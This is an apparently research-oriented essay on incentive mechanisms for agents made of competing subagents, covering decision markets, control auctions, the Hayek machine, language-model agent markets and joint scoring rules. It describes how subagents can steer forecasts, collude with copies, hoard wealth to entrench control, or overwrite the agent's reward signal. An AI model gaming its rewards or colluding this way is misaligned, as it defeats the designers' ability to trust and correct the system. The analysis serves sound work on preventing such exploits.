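Some actions are so harmful that even a small chance of taking them is unacceptable. An agent that takes a disastrous action with probability 0.001 at each decision has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand decisions. A designer can remove such actions from the list, but this again gives power to any subagent that can influence the list.

A promise to choose at random may also be hard to believe. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who knows which developer is faster won't want to hire the slower one because of a lottery. If the manager secretly overrules half of the draws for the first developer, the real chance is 0.05 while the payments still assume 0.1. Forecasts about that developer then earn half of what they should, and experts again have a reason to sway the choice. A designer can build the lottery into a composite agent, but must prevent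 the subagents with the most weight from overruling the draw, since they will usually prefer some other action. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and that a learning program needs more data as those probabilities shrink. Hudson proves that when forecasters who know the same things compete, the agent needs to randomize only among actions it would be willing to try.

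*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids random choice. The principal has a private clue about an action and pays the experts for predicting the clue instead of the outcome. In the paper's simulations, the clue is favourable with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An expert who gives the action a chance q of success should give a favourable clue a chance of (1 + q)/3, from which the principal can work out q. Because the principal already has the clue, the experts' pay doesn't depend on which action it takes, so it can always take the best one. Programs trained this way chose about as well as a Bayesian with access to all their information.

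However, the reward for accuracy is smaller. An error of 0.1 about the action becomes an error of 0.033 about the clue, which the quadratic score penalizes a ninth as much. If the principal has no clue of its own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest getting one from an adviser who receives a share of the principal's profit, or from two experts whom the principal pays for agreeing with each other. Neither the adviser nor the experts may collude with the forecasters. In a composite agent, the subagent that supplied the clue could decide how much weight the others gained.

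### When a random action differs from a chosen one

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that takes each action with at least a small probability. This solves the original problem of the 5 and the 10, since the agent learns what the 10 is worth and takes it in all but a small fraction of rounds. But random trials only show what happens when the agent takes an action at random. The result may be different when the agent takes the action on purpose, for instance because the action is then more or less predictable.

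Garrabrant illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which an agent's reward depends on what someone predicted it would do. The agent can take either 5 or 10. It gains a little by taking the 10 instead of the 5, and much more if the predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, so neither can tell in advance when the agent will act at random. Suppose the agent receives the amount it takes plus 100 times the probability that the predictor gave to the 5, and that it decides by tossing a fair coin in 2% of rounds.

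| The agent's habit | Predicted chance of the 5 | Utility of taking the 5 | Utility of taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| Usually takes the 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

In any single round, the prediction is already fixed, so taking the 10 is worth 5 more. The agent learns this from its random trials and switches to the 10. The predictor then learns to expect the 10, and the agent's utility falls from 104 to 11.

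Paying correctly for forecasts would not prevent this. Suppose A says that the 10 is worth 5 more in any round, and B says that an agent in the habit of taking the 5 will do far better. Both are right, but the market scores only forecasts about single rounds, so it cannot reward B. Garrabrant describes the same failure in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. If both start by cooperating, the agent's random defections surprise the opponent and earn high payoffs, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this, and both end up worse off.

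An agent could test habits instead of single actions, for example by taking the 5 for many rounds in a row so the predictor had time to adjust. The market could then score B's forecast. But each test would take much longer, and a bad habit would do more damage than one bad action.

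## Making subagents pay for control through auctions

A composite agent can sell its subagents the right to choose its action, instead of asking them what each action would bring. Each subagent names an action and a price. The highest bidder gets its action, pays its price and keeps whatever reward follows. A subagent therefore loses money if its action earns less than it paid, and the agent never has to act at random. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) built a theory of rational choice around such an auction in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. They call an agent that meets their standard a boundedly rational inductive agent, because it has limited computing power and learns from experience.

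### Promises and records

In every round, the agent chooses one of a set of actions and gets a reward between 0 and 1. Each subagent recommends an action and promises a reward. It bids the amount it promises, or all its wealth if it owns less. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder and uses that bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every subagent then gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n i²) for subagent i in round n.

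The standard has two parts. First, the agent must not overestimate its rewards. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ is the reward, the average of eₜ − rₜ must not stay above zero in the long run. Second, the agent must cover every subagent, which means that if a subagent promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the subagent's record must fall without limit. This record is the sum of rewards minus promises over the rounds in which the agent tested the subagent by taking its recommended action. An agent that always estimated 0 would never overestimate, but it would fail to cover a subagent that promises 0.5 and delivers it.

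Simple bookkeeping shows that the auction meets both conditions. The subagents' total wealth equals all the allowances so far, plus the rewards, minus the winning bids. Nobody can bid more than it owns, so this total is never negative, and therefore

Σ(eₜ − rₜ) ≤ total allowance.

The example allowance pays out at most 1.64/n in round n, or 12.3 in total over the first thousand rounds. Over that period, the agent's estimates can therefore exceed its rewards by at most 0.012 per round on average, and this limit keeps shrinking as more rounds pass. As for coverage, a subagent that promises more than the winning bid and still loses must own less than it promised, and so less than 1. Since its total allowance grows without limit, it must have lost nearly all of that money by earning less than it promised.

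Suppose that in each round some action is sure to yield a reward of at least L, which may vary from round to round, and that a subagent can quickly work out which action it is. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the agent's average reward is at least the average of L. A subagent that recommends this action and promises L always delivers at least that much, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimates are at least L, and because it doesn't overestimate, its average reward must be at least the average of L. The same holds for actions whose rewards are random or too hard to compute, with the mean reward in place of L.

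The agent needs slightly more computing power than its subagents. If a subagent could predict the agent's action, it could promise a reward of 1 for a different action every time, and the agent would never test the promise.

### A and B bid for the next action

Suppose x always pays 0.5 and y always pays 0.8. A recommends x and promises 0.9, while B recommends y and honestly promises 0.8. Both start with nothing, A comes first on the list for allowances, and A wins the tie in the first round.

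| Round | A's bid | B's bid | Action | Winner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | x | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | x | −0.40 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.61 | x | −0.40 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.65 | x | −0.19 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.68 | y | +0.12 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.80 | y | 0 |
| 11 | 0.84 | 0.80 | x | −0.34 |
| 12 | 0.59 | 0.80 | y | 0 |

A loses 0.4 per round as long as it can afford its promise. After that, it has to save its allowance for each new attempt, and each gap between attempts is about a third longer than the last. A wins 23 of the first 1,000 rounds, and the agent's average reward is 0.793.

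The futarchy exploit fails here because a subagent that makes a low promise just loses the auction. A can call y worthless, but B's bid of 0.8 still wins. To keep the agent from taking y, A has to outbid B by paying more than 0.8 for x, which returns only 0.5. The agent then gets 0.3 less than it would have from y, and A loses slightly more than 0.3. Whenever a subagent outbids an honest rival, it loses at least as much as the agent does.

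A subagent also gains nothing by making its own forecast come true. Suppose A promises a reward of only 0.2, wins the right to carry a tray of glasses, and then drops the tray so that the reward is exactly 0.2. A's prediction was perfect, but it earns nothing. In the betting market, by contrast, a winning bet that the tray would fall raised A's share of the wealth from 1% to just over 50%.

The auction also handles the version of Newcomb's problem in which random trials taught the agent to take the 10. If the predictor can run the same auction, it foresees the choice. Taking the 5 then yields 105, including the full bonus of 100 for being expected to take it, while taking the 10 yields only 10. A subagent that recommends the 5 and promises 105, scaled to between 0 and 1, always keeps its promise, so the agent learns to take the 5.

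Oesterheld and colleagues use a related example to argue against judging an agent by how far its reward falls short of what another action would have given, which is the usual standard for algorithms such as EXP3. Let p be the probability that the agent takes action x. Action x gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and action y gives p/4 more than x. An agent that always takes x receives 0.75, which is 0.25 less than y would have given. An agent that always takes y has no shortfall but receives only 0.25, so minimizing the shortfall would leave the agent with a third of the reward it could get by always taking x.

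### What a subagent can still gain

A subagent with no close rival can win with a low bid and save the difference between that bid and the payoff. If only B knows that y pays 0.8, and nobody else offers more than 0.5, B can bid 0.51 and gain 0.29 per round. After 100 rounds, B has saved 29 units. If it then wants x for reasons of its own, it can outbid an honest rival's 0.8 for more than 90 rounds. Charging the winner the second-highest bid instead of its own wouldn't prevent this, because B would still pay only 0.5. B's savings stop growing once another subagent learns to promise 0.8, but B keeps what it has already saved.

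The auction also relies on the losers having no influence over what happens next. Suppose B pays 0.8 to carry the tray, and A, which lost the bid but still controls the grip, lets it fall. B gets no reward and loses 0.8. A gains nothing immediately, but B is now poorer, so A can win later rounds with lower bids.

Tampering with the reward is worse, because the guarantee then works against the designer. If some action overwrites the agent's reward signal with a 1, a subagent that recommends it and promises a reward of 1 is always right. By the theorem, the agent's average reward must then approach 1, as it would if the agent took that action nearly every time. The rich traders in Ngo's model needed votes to make rewards easy, but here a subagent needs only a single truthful bid. The reward has to come from a source that no subagent can alter.

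The guarantees hold only in the limit, which may be very far off. With an allowance of 1/(n i²), the fifth subagent on the list needs about 150,000 rounds to save enough for a bid of 0.5, if it earns nothing else. The tenth needs about 3 × 10²¹. The proofs also work with a larger allowance of 1/(√n i²), which cuts these times to about 50 and 660 rounds. But the agent's estimates may then exceed its rewards by 0.10 per round over the first thousand rounds, compared with 0.012 under the smaller allowance.

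Allowances fund tests of bad actions as well as good ones. If the first subagent on the list keeps promising 1 for an action whose reward is 0, then over a thousand rounds the smaller allowance gives it enough for nine tests against a rival that bids 0.8. Since rewards can't go below 0, the subagent pays no more for a disaster than for an ordinary failure. A designer still has to remove actions that are too dangerous to try even once.

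### Why an adviser can only sell the reward

The agent learns from the auction only which action to take and how much reward to expect. A subagent that knows the tray will arrive wet, or that the reward will vary widely, has no reason to report it. Paying extra for a full forecast of what will follow the recommended action would make the subagent favour actions whose results are easy to predict, like the expert who preferred a likely failure to a coin toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no such payment can strictly reward accuracy about anything except the action's expected utility without also giving the adviser a reason to recommend the wrong action.

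The payment must also be affine in the principal's utility, meaning that for any given report it is a fixed amount plus a fixed multiple of the utility. For example, the principal is indifferent between an action that is sure to yield 0.5 and one that yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the adviser expected to earn more from the sure action, it would still recommend that action when the gamble was slightly better for the principal, and it would make the opposite mistake if it expected to earn more from the gamble. So the payment for 0.5 must be halfway between the payments for 0 and 1. The multiple can't be negative, or the adviser would look for the worst action.

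Oesterheld and Conitzer describe every such payment as a sale of shares in the principal's project. In a simple version, the price rises with each successive fraction of a share, so buying q shares costs q²/2 in total. An adviser who expects the project to yield 0.8 buys 0.8 of a share for 0.32 and expects to receive 0.64 from it. The amount bought reveals the utility the adviser expects, and owning the share gives the adviser a reason to recommend the best action. The adviser's payoff, after subtracting the purchase price, is half the payment 2Uu − U² that Chen and Kash used for a single expert.

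The winner of the auction pays its own bid for one whole share, so it wants the agent to do as well as possible. But it has no reason to bid what the share is worth if a lower bid would win.

The principal can still pay for forecasts of anything it observes that doesn't depend on its choice, such as whether it rains in the morning. For a composite agent, this suggests using a separate currency for bets on rain. Otherwise, a subagent that forecasts rain well could use its winnings to outbid others for actions it knows nothing about.

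### Selling the world to the next subagent

Oesterheld and colleagues consider only the reward for the present decision, even though one decision may determine which others come later. Suppose action x yields a reward of 0.5 today and y yields 0.6. After x, only A understands tomorrow's decision: A can earn 0.9 from it, and its rivals will bid at most 0.3. After y, tomorrow's decision is easy, and any subagent can earn 1 from it. A can pay just over 0.6 for control today and choose x, losing about 0.1, then pay just over 0.3 tomorrow and gain about 0.6. The agent receives 1.4 over the two days instead of 1.6. No other subagent has a reason to pay more today to choose y, because competition for the easy decision tomorrow would push its price up to 1 and leave no profit.

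An older design avoids this by having each winner pay its bid to the previous winner. The subagent that takes y today receives 0.6 from the world and up to 1 from tomorrow's winner, so it can afford to bid up to 1.6. A can earn at most 1.4 by taking x, so it loses the auction.

John Holland introduced such payments in the 1980s. He called his system the bucket brigade because money passes backward from each rule to the earlier rules that helped activate it. The system allowed two kinds of cheating. Rules that were active when a reward arrived could share it, so a rule could profit just by being active at the right time, even if it did harm. Money could also appear from nothing, according to Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. They add that a later design by Schmidhuber kept the amount of money fixed but still let agents steal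 from one another.

Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, proposed the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. It auctions the whole world to one agent at a time. Only the owner may act on the world, collect its rewards or sell it. This also rules out the trick with the tray, provided that the owner controls A's grip. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, state the principles: everything has an owner, every trade is voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. Under these principles, if agents accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing the total reward that the agents collect from the world.

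Baum and Durdanovic tested a version of the machine on a puzzle in which it had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks, and received a reward only at the end. Its agents began as random computer code. In the best run, it solved almost 90% of problems with 200 blocks, with hundreds of agents acting in turn. The other learning methods they tried got no further than eight blocks. For the 200-block result, they had given the machine a function that counted the correctly placed blocks. Without it, the machine reached about 50 blocks. It also solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in a sliding-car game, but never more than nine in the same run.

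In their experiments with broken rules, the agents learned to exploit any way the system contained to create money, which sometimes came from a programming error, and they stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When a lottery picked the winner, with chances proportional to the bids, the machine never solved a problem with more than six blocks. A low bidder could then take control from an agent that had improved the world and pay too little for the improvement, because the rules didn't adjust payments for the odds of winning.

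An allowance also creates money, so a boundedly rational inductive agent seems to break Baum's rule. Its guarantee against overestimation still holds because the total allowance per round shrinks toward zero. If every subagent received a constant income, a bad subagent could afford to buy control at regular intervals forever, and the guarantee would fail.

Ownership gives a subagent a new way to keep control. It can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. An owner that cares only about money will sell when someone offers more than it could earn, but one that wants to keep taking x need not. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) suggests charging the owner a small share of its wealth as rent at every step. At a rent of 1%, an owner with 20 units and no income can keep outbidding a rival for about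 320 steps if the rival bids 0.8. Rent limits entrenchment, but the limit depends on how much the owner had saved and what it earns while it owns the world.

The Hayek machine has also proved hard to reproduce. In 2001, Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version, and it stalled at stacks of about five blocks. When they installed five agents that Baum and Durdanovic had reported as a complete solution, the machine built stacks of 20 within 800 attempts. Letting those agents produce exact copies of themselves slowed it down, probably because each newcomer bid slightly more than the current winner and so always won. After Kwee and colleagues gave the machine one bit of memory, it did solve a small maze in which two places looked identical. Some agents earned money by setting the bit correctly for the agents that acted after them.

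### Second prices and copies

With first-price bids, a subagent has to guess how low it can bid and still win. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so in a single sale each subagent does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) used this auction to sell control at each step and compared three ways of handling the payments.

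| Payment rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First price | Highest bid | Highest bid | A buyer without close rivals underbids |
| Second price | Second-highest bid | Highest bid | The market creates the difference |
| Second price, money conserved | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | A seller with only one keen buyer gets too little |

If the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the next-highest, a buyer can raise its winning bid without paying more. Two subagents could use this to enrich each other. Suppose subagent A leaves the world in a state for which subagent B bids 100, and the next-highest bid is 0.8. A receives 100, B pays 0.8, and the market supplies the remaining 99.2.

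An absurdly high bid can also let the wrong subagent keep control. Chang and colleagues give an example with two bidders, one that can earn 1 from acting and one that can earn 2. If the weaker one bids 100 and the stronger one bids 0, neither has a reason to change its bid. The weaker bidder pays nothing and earns 1, while the stronger would have to pay 100 to earn 2. As in the futarchy exploit, the bidder loses nothing by making the threat because nobody tests it. A limit on bids would weaken the threat, but the usual limit is the bidder's wealth, so a rich subagent could still make it.

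Chang and colleagues fix this by creating at least two copies of every bidder. If everyone bids honestly, the two highest bids are equal, so all three payment rules agree and no money is created. They prove that honest bidding is an equilibrium, in which the agents together follow the best possible policy. It isn't the only equilibrium, since one copy could bid 100 while all the others bid 0. The copies help mainly during learning, because a rival can take advantage when a bidder strays from its true value.

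The experiments support this. In one, the agents had to move along a row of positions to a goal with a reward of 0.8. Without copies, no payment rule led to the best policy. Under the two rules that conserved money, bids fell almost to zero, so agents far from the goal earned nothing for moving toward it. Under the plain second-price rule, the agent that moved away from the goal outbid the one that moved toward it, even with copies. The agents learned fastest with copies and a second-price rule that conserved money.

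### Markets of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as agents instead of simple programs. Every agent is the same model with different instructions, and each winner pays its bid to the previous winner. A newcomer's first bid is slightly higher than any rival's, so the system has to test it at least once. The bid then stays fixed, so an agent can't lower it when rivals are weak or raise it to block one. The system charges agents rent, removes bankrupt ones and creates variants of rich ones.

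The best population of agents, each limited to short answers, improved from 15.9% to 57.0% correct on a set of mathematics problems. A single unrestricted copy of the model scored 51.9%. But the average across runs was 43.9%, so the market did not reliably beat the single model. Raising the rent, or raising or lowering the rewards, reduced the average to between 39.0% and 41.8%. These results show that payments can organize useful work, but a high score doesn't prove that the richest agents earned their wealth by contributing to it.

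Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, object that exact copies make no sense in a market with real owners, because competition between copies reduces their profit to zero. Nobody would pay to enter such a market, and no owner would copy its own agent. But with only one possible buyer, the price collapses, and the agents that did the earlier work can't cover their costs. They therefore studied agents that were similar but not identical, and trained them to bid below their true values. In tests, these agents made a profit and still solved more tasks than systems with a central controller.

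The profit that attracts outside firms is a danger inside a composite agent, because a subagent can save it and later spend it on control. Subagents don't need an incentive to take part, so a designer can remove the profit by copying them. This works only if the copies compete. If two copies of A both want the agent to take action x, one can bid nothing and let the other buy control at a low price.

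Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose dividing the world into many goods, so that each subagent buys only the parts it needs and can change only what it owns. This would limit how much a subagent could control through any one purchase. They leave open how to compute the prices and how to define ownership when subagents see only part of the world. Ownership is hard to define in the tray example because if A owns the grip and B owns the glasses, A can still break the glasses B paid for.

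## Scoring forecasters against rivals who know the same things

Competition can also keep forecasters honest when the agent asks what each action would bring and makes its own choice. Under the joint scoring rule proposed by Hudson, each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals. With n forecasters, the payment to forecaster i is

sᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ sⱼ,

where every score is for the action that the agent took. The payments always add up to zero. The underlying score can be any strictly proper one that treats all outcomes alike, so the designer doesn't have to put a value on each outcome. For a lone forecaster, Othman and Sandholm showed that no such score works when the agent always takes the action with the best forecast.

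### Why nobody gains from a predictable action

Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 if the agent takes action x and 0.2 if it takes y. An honest forecaster expects a logarithmic score of −0.69 if the agent takes x and −0.50 if it takes y, because y's outcome is more predictable. A lone forecaster could therefore gain 0.19 in expected score by claiming that x has only a 0.1 chance of success, so that the agent takes y.

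Now A and B both know the true chances. If the agent takes x, A's payment is −0.69 − (−0.69) = 0. If the agent takes y, both scores rise by 0.19, so A's payment is −0.50 − (−0.50) = 0. Hudson points out that making the world less predictable wouldn't help A either, because it would lower both scores equally.

This removes the reason to steer, but A and B might still settle on the same false forecast. Hudson prevents this with an optimistic decision rule. For each action, the agent believes whichever forecast it likes best, then takes the action that looks best.

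| Forecasts | Action taken | A's expected payment | B's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | x | 0 | 0 |
| A says 0.1 for x | x | −0.51 | +0.51 |
| A says 0.6 for y | y | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Both say 0.1 for x | y | 0 | 0 |

A can't block x by understating it, because the agent follows B's forecast and then scores A on x. If both understate x, either can report 0.5, get the agent to take x, and win 0.51 from the other. If both overstate y, either can switch to the true forecast without changing the action and win 0.33. So forecasts are stable only if they lead the agent to take x.

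Hudson's main theorem covers two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities, and any number of outcomes. In every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports that no forecaster can profitably change on its own, the agent takes its favourite action and every forecaster is honest about that action. Honesty about all the actions is always an equilibrium. The proof starts from the fact that an honest forecaster scores at least as well as its rivals on any action, so it can expect at least zero. Since the payments add up to zero, every forecaster expects exactly zero in equilibrium, so the reports can't be an equilibrium if a lie gives a rival a chance to profit.

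Hudson gives the example of a hospital deciding whether to give a patient extra care. The patient has a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. A lone forecaster would say that extra care makes death even more likely, so that the hospital withholds it, because a 90% risk is easier to predict than a 20% one. If a second forecaster also knew the truth, the hospital would believe the more hopeful forecast, give the care, and penalize the forecaster who lied.

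The theorem guarantees much less about the actions the agent rejects. Suppose the true chances are 50% for x and 20% for y. Under the logarithmic score, A could put y anywhere from about 4% to just under 50%. If A went below 4%, B could profit by claiming slightly more than 50% for y, because the agent would then take y and B would score better than A. Under the quadratic score, A could give y a 0% chance. Forecasts have to be closer to the truth for actions that are nearly as good as the best one. If y's true chance were 45%, A could go no lower than about 40% under the logarithmic score.

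### Averages, lotteries and long lists

An agent may not want to ignore its less optimistic forecasters. Hudson proves that it can use the average forecast instead if there are exactly two forecasters and its preferences satisfy a standard condition that every expected utility maximizer meets. Suppose the true chances are 0.9 for x and 0.8 for y, but both forecasters report 0.1 for x and 0.8 for y. One of them can switch to reporting 0.9 for x and 0 for y. The averages become 0.5 for x and 0.4 for y, so the agent takes x and that forecaster wins with an honest forecast for x.

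With three forecasters, this can fail. If all three report 0.1 for x and 0.8 for y, the agent takes y. One forecaster could switch to 1 for x and 0 for y, but the averages would then be 0.4 for x and 0.53 for y, so the agent would still take y. No forecaster can correct the error alone, but two could correct it together and profit at the third's expense. Alternatively, the agent can pick one forecaster at random and take the action that forecaster rates highest, which gives an honest forecaster a chance to have x tested.

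Hudson proves that this zero-sum score is the only symmetric score that gives these guarantees for every set of preferences the agent might have, except for versions that add a term depending only on the rivals' forecasts. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce the right incentives by accident.

Honesty about every action becomes strictly best for the forecasters if the agent instead takes an action they disagree about whenever there is one. This rule works only if the forecasters make no errors, because even small errors would make them disagree about nearly every action, and the agent's choice would then have nothing to do with its preferences. A lottery limited to acceptable actions is safer. Under mild conditions, it makes the forecasters honest about every action the lottery could select, and the agent does not have to divide the scores by the actions' probabilities of being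 chosen.

Vague actions leave room for steering even if forecasters have no incentive to lie about the choice between them. In Hudson's example, a diner who asks only about restaurants might still let the forecast influence which dish to order. The diner should ask about dishes instead, but this makes the list of options long. Hudson shows that an agent can repeatedly split such a list in half and ask what would follow from choosing within each half, so a thousand options take ten comparisons. The agent can also have someone predict which option will win, then make a single comparison between that option and the rest as a group.

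### Training a network against itself

Hudson tested the joint score on small neural networks. Each problem had eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker had random preferences and was more likely to take actions with higher forecast utility. Training directly encouraged steering, because it rewarded a forecaster for every effect its forecasts had on its score, including the effect of changing which action the decision maker took.

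The first experiment compared three kinds of training. One used the ordinary score. Another scored the network relative to a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The third used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same network, then scored each forecast relative to the other.

With the ordinary score, the network became the most accurate of the three about the actions taken. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. The network had an incentive to steer the decision maker away from actions it forecast badly, which left those forecasts uncorrected. Under both versions of the joint score, accuracy and utility kept rising.

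In the second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Making them compete against identical copies removed the steering about as well as no longer rewarding them for influencing the choice. Identical forecasts score equally on every action, so changing the action can't change the reward. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed the steering faster and more completely. Hudson suggests that the more accurate forecaster had a reason to get the disputed action chosen, which led to bad forecasts being corrected.

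The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic score, added more competitors, or first trained the networks on historical data. However, the decision maker in the main experiments had some chance of choosing any action, so those experiments did not test an agent that always takes the action it thinks best. One check limited the choice to actions with above-median expected utility, and the results showed no major change. The competing forecasts also came from the same network, so the competitors had nearly the same information.

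### When the rival knows less

Subagents in a betting market must disagree to have anything to bet on, but their payments are already zero-sum. When A and B are Kelly bettors, the logarithm of A's odds against B changes by A's logarithmic score minus B's, which is the joint score for two forecasters. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying each forecaster relative to the average of the others for events that nobody influences, and *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* later drew the connection to Kelly bets. So an internal market lacks only the shared knowledge and, usually, the optimistic decision rule.

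Suppose B knows nothing and gives every action a 0.5 chance. B's expected score is then −0.69 whatever the agent does, which gives A a fixed bonus. With true chances of 0.5 for x and 0.2 for y, A again expects to score 0.19 more from y than from x. If the agent averages the forecasts, A can say 0.1 for x and 0.2 for y. The averages are 0.3 and 0.35, so the agent chooses y and A gets the extra 0.19 in expected score. Under the optimistic rule, the agent would believe B's 0.5 for both actions, and A's accurate forecast of 0.2 for y would have no effect.

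The optimistic rule also lets A exaggerate. In the earlier case, A correctly gives success a 0.7 chance after x and a 0.8 chance after y, while B agrees about y but gives success a 0.5 chance after x.

| How the agent uses forecasts | A's false claim | Action taken | A's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages them | 0.3 for y | x | +0.082 |
| Believes the best one | 0.3 for y | y | −0.53 |
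| Believes the best one | 0.81 for x | x | +0.047 |

In the last row, A loses something by overstating x, but B's forecast for x is even worse. The agent's chance of success falls by ten percentage points. B won't object, because it expects to win 0.24 from A's exaggeration.

Giving the optimistic rule to a composite agent creates a further problem because the rule ignores the subagents' weights. A subagent with a thousandth of the wealth could choose the action by making the most hopeful forecast, and it would lose very little if it was wrong. The auction avoided this by not letting any subagent promise more than it could pay.

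A better score probably won't remove the need for forecasters to know the same things. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that their limits on paying a single adviser also apply to several experts whose private information could overturn the others' advice. One of these limits is that no expert may profit from failure. The joint score breaks it whenever two forecasts differ, because the expert who gave success the lower chance gains if the action fails.

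Two subagents with different beliefs could divide the work instead. One recommends an action and receives a share of the resulting utility. The other sees the recommendation, forecasts its outcome, and receives an ordinary proper score. The forecaster has no influence over the choice, so both do best by being honest. But the agent must now be able to measure the utility of the outcome, and it will follow a bad recommendation even if the forecaster knows of a better action.

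### A copy for every trader

A designer can give a subagent a rival that knows the same things by copying it. One proposal for logical inductors gives every trader a duplicate with the same information and makes the pair's earnings sum to zero. Hudson thinks zero-sum competition could resolve the futarchy exploit in logical inductors with only minor changes to how they work.

In the case of the 5 and the 10, suppose A and its copy both know that the 10 is worth 10, but A calls it worthless. If the agent acts on the most optimistic forecast, the copy can report the truth, get the agent to take the 10, and win A's money. If A and its copy both sincerely believe that the 10 is worthless, neither has any reason to correct the other, and an agent that averages the forecasts may never take the 10. Its estimate of the 10's value will then be left over from a time when the market was less sure what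 the agent would do. That estimate may be reasonable, but no bet ever tests it.

The repair also prevents wealth from shifting toward the pairs that forecast better. If each pair's earnings add up to zero, the pair's total wealth never changes. After ten days of betting on rain, A and its copy would still have as much wealth as B and its copy, although B's forecasts were far better. To reward better forecasts, money has to move between pairs as well, which brings back some of the incentive to steer.

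Suppose, for example, that each trader receives its score minus its copy's, plus its score minus the other pair's. When A claims 0.81 for x in the earlier example, it wins 0.047 from B's pair and loses 0.035 to its own copy, so A still gains by lying. If the contest between pairs counted for only a tenth as much, A would lie only when y was at most about five percentage points better than x, but wealth would move from worse forecasters to better ones a tenth as fast.

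Copies may also cooperate. If the agent averages all four forecasts, A and its copy can both claim 0.3 for y. The agent then takes x, and each of them wins 0.082 from the other pair. If one of them told the truth about y, the agent would take y and the truthful copy would win 0.53 from its twin, which is less than it would win from seven rounds of lying together. Traders that cared only about the present round would take the 0.53. But a copy might also reason that its twin runs the same program and will do whatever it does, so it can't betray its twin.

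If traders can make copies of themselves, the plain average gives them a reason to do so. With three forecasters, one that splits in two multiplies its total payment by 4/3, because its copies now make up part of the average that its rivals must beat. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, solve this by weighting the average by how much each forecaster stakes. A forecaster with stake mᵢ gets back

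mᵢ (1 + sᵢ − Σⱼ mⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ mⱼ),

with scores between 0 and 1. The payments exactly use up the stakes, honesty is best even when beliefs differ, and splitting a stake among copies gains nothing. These guarantees assume that the forecasters can't influence the outcome. The formula also gives a rich subagent little reason to be accurate, because its own score makes up most of the average. A subagent with 90% of the stakes keeps only a tenth of any improvement in its score, per unit staked.

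Honesty maximizes the expected difference between a forecaster's score and its rival's, but not the chance of finishing ahead. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* models forecasters who care about beating a rival and finds that they should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1. Suppose A and its copy both believe the chance of success is 0.7. If the copy reports 0.7 and A reports 0.71, A scores about 0.0002 lower on average but finishes ahead 70% of the time. A designer who hands control to whichever subagent is ahead would therefore reward exaggeration.

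Traders may also care which action the agent takes. When A and B both understated x in the first example, either could have gained 0.51 by correcting the lie. If each valued the agent taking y at more than 0.51, neither would correct it, even without an agreement. A trader's copy is especially likely to share its preferences, so copying traders does least to prevent this kind of lie.

Hudson also accepts that forecasters who can act on the world can make their own forecasts more accurate than their rivals', though a model that only predicts has no such power by default. Giving a rival a copy of A's knowledge doesn't remove A's advantage if A controls the grip on a tray of glasses. A can secretly decide whether to drop the tray, and once it has decided, it has information the rival lacks.
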